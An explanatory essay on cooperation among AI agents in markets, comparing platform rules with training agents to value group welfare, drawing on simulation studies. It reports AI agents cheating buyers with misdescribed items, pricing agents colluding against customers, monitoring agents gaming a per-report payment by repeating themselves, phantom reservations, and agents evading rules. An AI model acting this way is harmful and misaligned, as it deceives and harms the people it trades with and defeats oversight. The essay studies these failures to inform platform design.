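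When agents had instructions to exploit other traders, 33% of their completed sales involved a missing or misdescribed item, up from 15% under ordinary instructions. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if every buyer who inspected an item had noticed these problems and refused to complete the purchase. In that recalculation, earnings were $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under instructions to cheat.

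Inspection would therefore remove nearly all the profit from cheating, without any fine. But this result is only calculated from the records, and the agents never traded under strict inspection. Buyers in the simulation could not inspect shipped goods before confirming a purchase, so dishonest sellers might insist on shipping.

### The case for changing the agents

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that better rules alone cannot solve the problem. They start from the idea of an incomplete contract, which treats some situations the same even though they call for different actions.

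For example, suppose ten agents share a service that can handle 100 requests. Two agents have 30 urgent requests each, and the other eight have 5 each, plus plenty of trivial ones. The platform has no way to identify urgent requests, so it caps every agent at 10. The eight agents fill their allowances with trivial requests, and the service turns away 40 urgent ones from the other two. If the agents cared about the whole group, they would send only the urgent requests, which total 100.

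Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap of a rule M as

Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)].

Here ω is the situation, W* is the highest total welfare possible in it, and E is the average over all situations. W(M, ω) is the highest total welfare that self-interested agents can reach in a stable outcome, where no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. According to the theorem, under one assumption, this gap is greater than zero for every rule the platform could use.

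The result depends mostly on the assumption that, whatever the rule, the best outcome will sometimes not be stable among self-interested agents. If so, the agents must lose something on average. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. In the example above, a price per request might be enough, because operators would pay for urgent requests and drop trivial ones even though the platform never learned which were which.

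The proposed remedy is an agent that maximises u + λW, where u is its own payoff, W is the group's total and λ is the weight it gives to the group. If λ is large enough, the best outcome becomes stable.

The researchers tested this in 27,000 short games. In the harder version, contracts could require agents to cooperate but could not be based on how much effort they made. In the prisoner's dilemma, self-interested agents scored 39% on a measure of total welfare with enforced contracts and 10% with unenforced written agreements. Agents told to maximise the group's total scored almost 100% without any contract. Without hidden effort, their lead over self-interested agents with enforced contracts shrank to 16 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. Rules that cover everything that matters can therefore achieve much of what better agents would.

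The experiment shows how useful group-minded agents would be, but it does not show that developers can reliably produce them. By default, four of the five models behaved almost entirely selfishly. A single selfish agent could also ruin a cooperative group, so Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might check one another's code before working together. A platform that required this check would add a system-level rule.

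Telling agents to work for the group can also reduce the value they achieve. In the POLIS experiment on sharing computing power, GPT-4.1 Mini agents with no cap achieved 99.7% of the potential value when each pursued its own payoff, but only 82.5% when told to maximise everyone's. Some of the agents given the group goal asked for far more than their own task needed because they were thinking about the whole system's demand. A congestion price raised their result to 96.8%. Abdullah X noticed this pattern only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test.

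It also matters which group an agent cares about. Two pricing agents that cared about each other's profits would be even better at keeping prices high, at their customers' expense.

### The reply from market designers

Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that an open platform cannot assume every agent has received the same moral instructions. Even if they all had, operators might abandon cooperative agents that earned less. CoopEval simulated this by letting more successful models become more common. Without an added rule, GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, cooperation became almost universal.

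This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' theorem, because every action that mattered in CoopEval could be observed when enforcing the contracts. On a real platform, the dispute is partly about how much of the agents' behavior can be observed when enforcing the rules.

Rules also influence the kind of agents developers produce. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, argue that when agents learn by trading, a market's payment rule becomes the reward they are trained on. In their simulated prediction markets, paying a monitoring agent for each report instead of for new evidence encouraged it to repeat itself, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation. A developer who trained agents in such a market could easily teach them to produce useless reports.

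Even agents that serve their users well can cause harm together. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine rival booking agents that make phantom restaurant reservations to get as many confirmed seats as possible for their users. The restaurants' own agents respond by overbooking, and restaurants that are officially full end the evening with empty tables. Requiring a deposit for each reservation would discourage phantom reservations without changing anyone's agent, though the agents might find another way to hold tables.

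The two sides disagree less than some of their papers' titles suggest. Huang and colleagues consider well-designed rules necessary, and Tewolde accepts that moral training can help where developers choose to use it. A company running its own agents can use both well-designed rules and moral training, but a marketplace usually controls only the rules.

### From small simulations to real platforms

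Agents in these experiments could choose only from a list of permitted actions, so they could not open a new account after being punished or invent a way around the rules, as OpenAI's agents did when they turned a software service into a message board. Chen's games had three agents, and in the POLIS file experiment only one agent made decisions. The simulations therefore probably underestimate evasion.

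Most of the models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may follow written rules more carefully, but they may also be better at finding loopholes. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable models can be less cooperative, and recommends explicit protocols, small incentives and control over what agents can see. The essay *why another round of prisoner’s dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* proposes studying which properties of agents lead to which outcomes, so that designers and regulators can look for those properties directly.

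The exact percentages and the ranking of rules are unlikely to carry over to a real platform. Some of the failures are more likely to, because they don't depend on the size of the simulation. For example, a check that relies on a label agents can edit is unsafe regardless of the number of agents.

A platform can also test a rule on its own agents. If it applied the rule to a random half of the accounts and the two halves traded with each other, the results would be misleading, since cheats could concentrate on the unprotected half. The platform could avoid that problem by switching the rule on and off for all accounts, as Stockholm did with its congestion charge, provided each period was long enough for operators to adapt.
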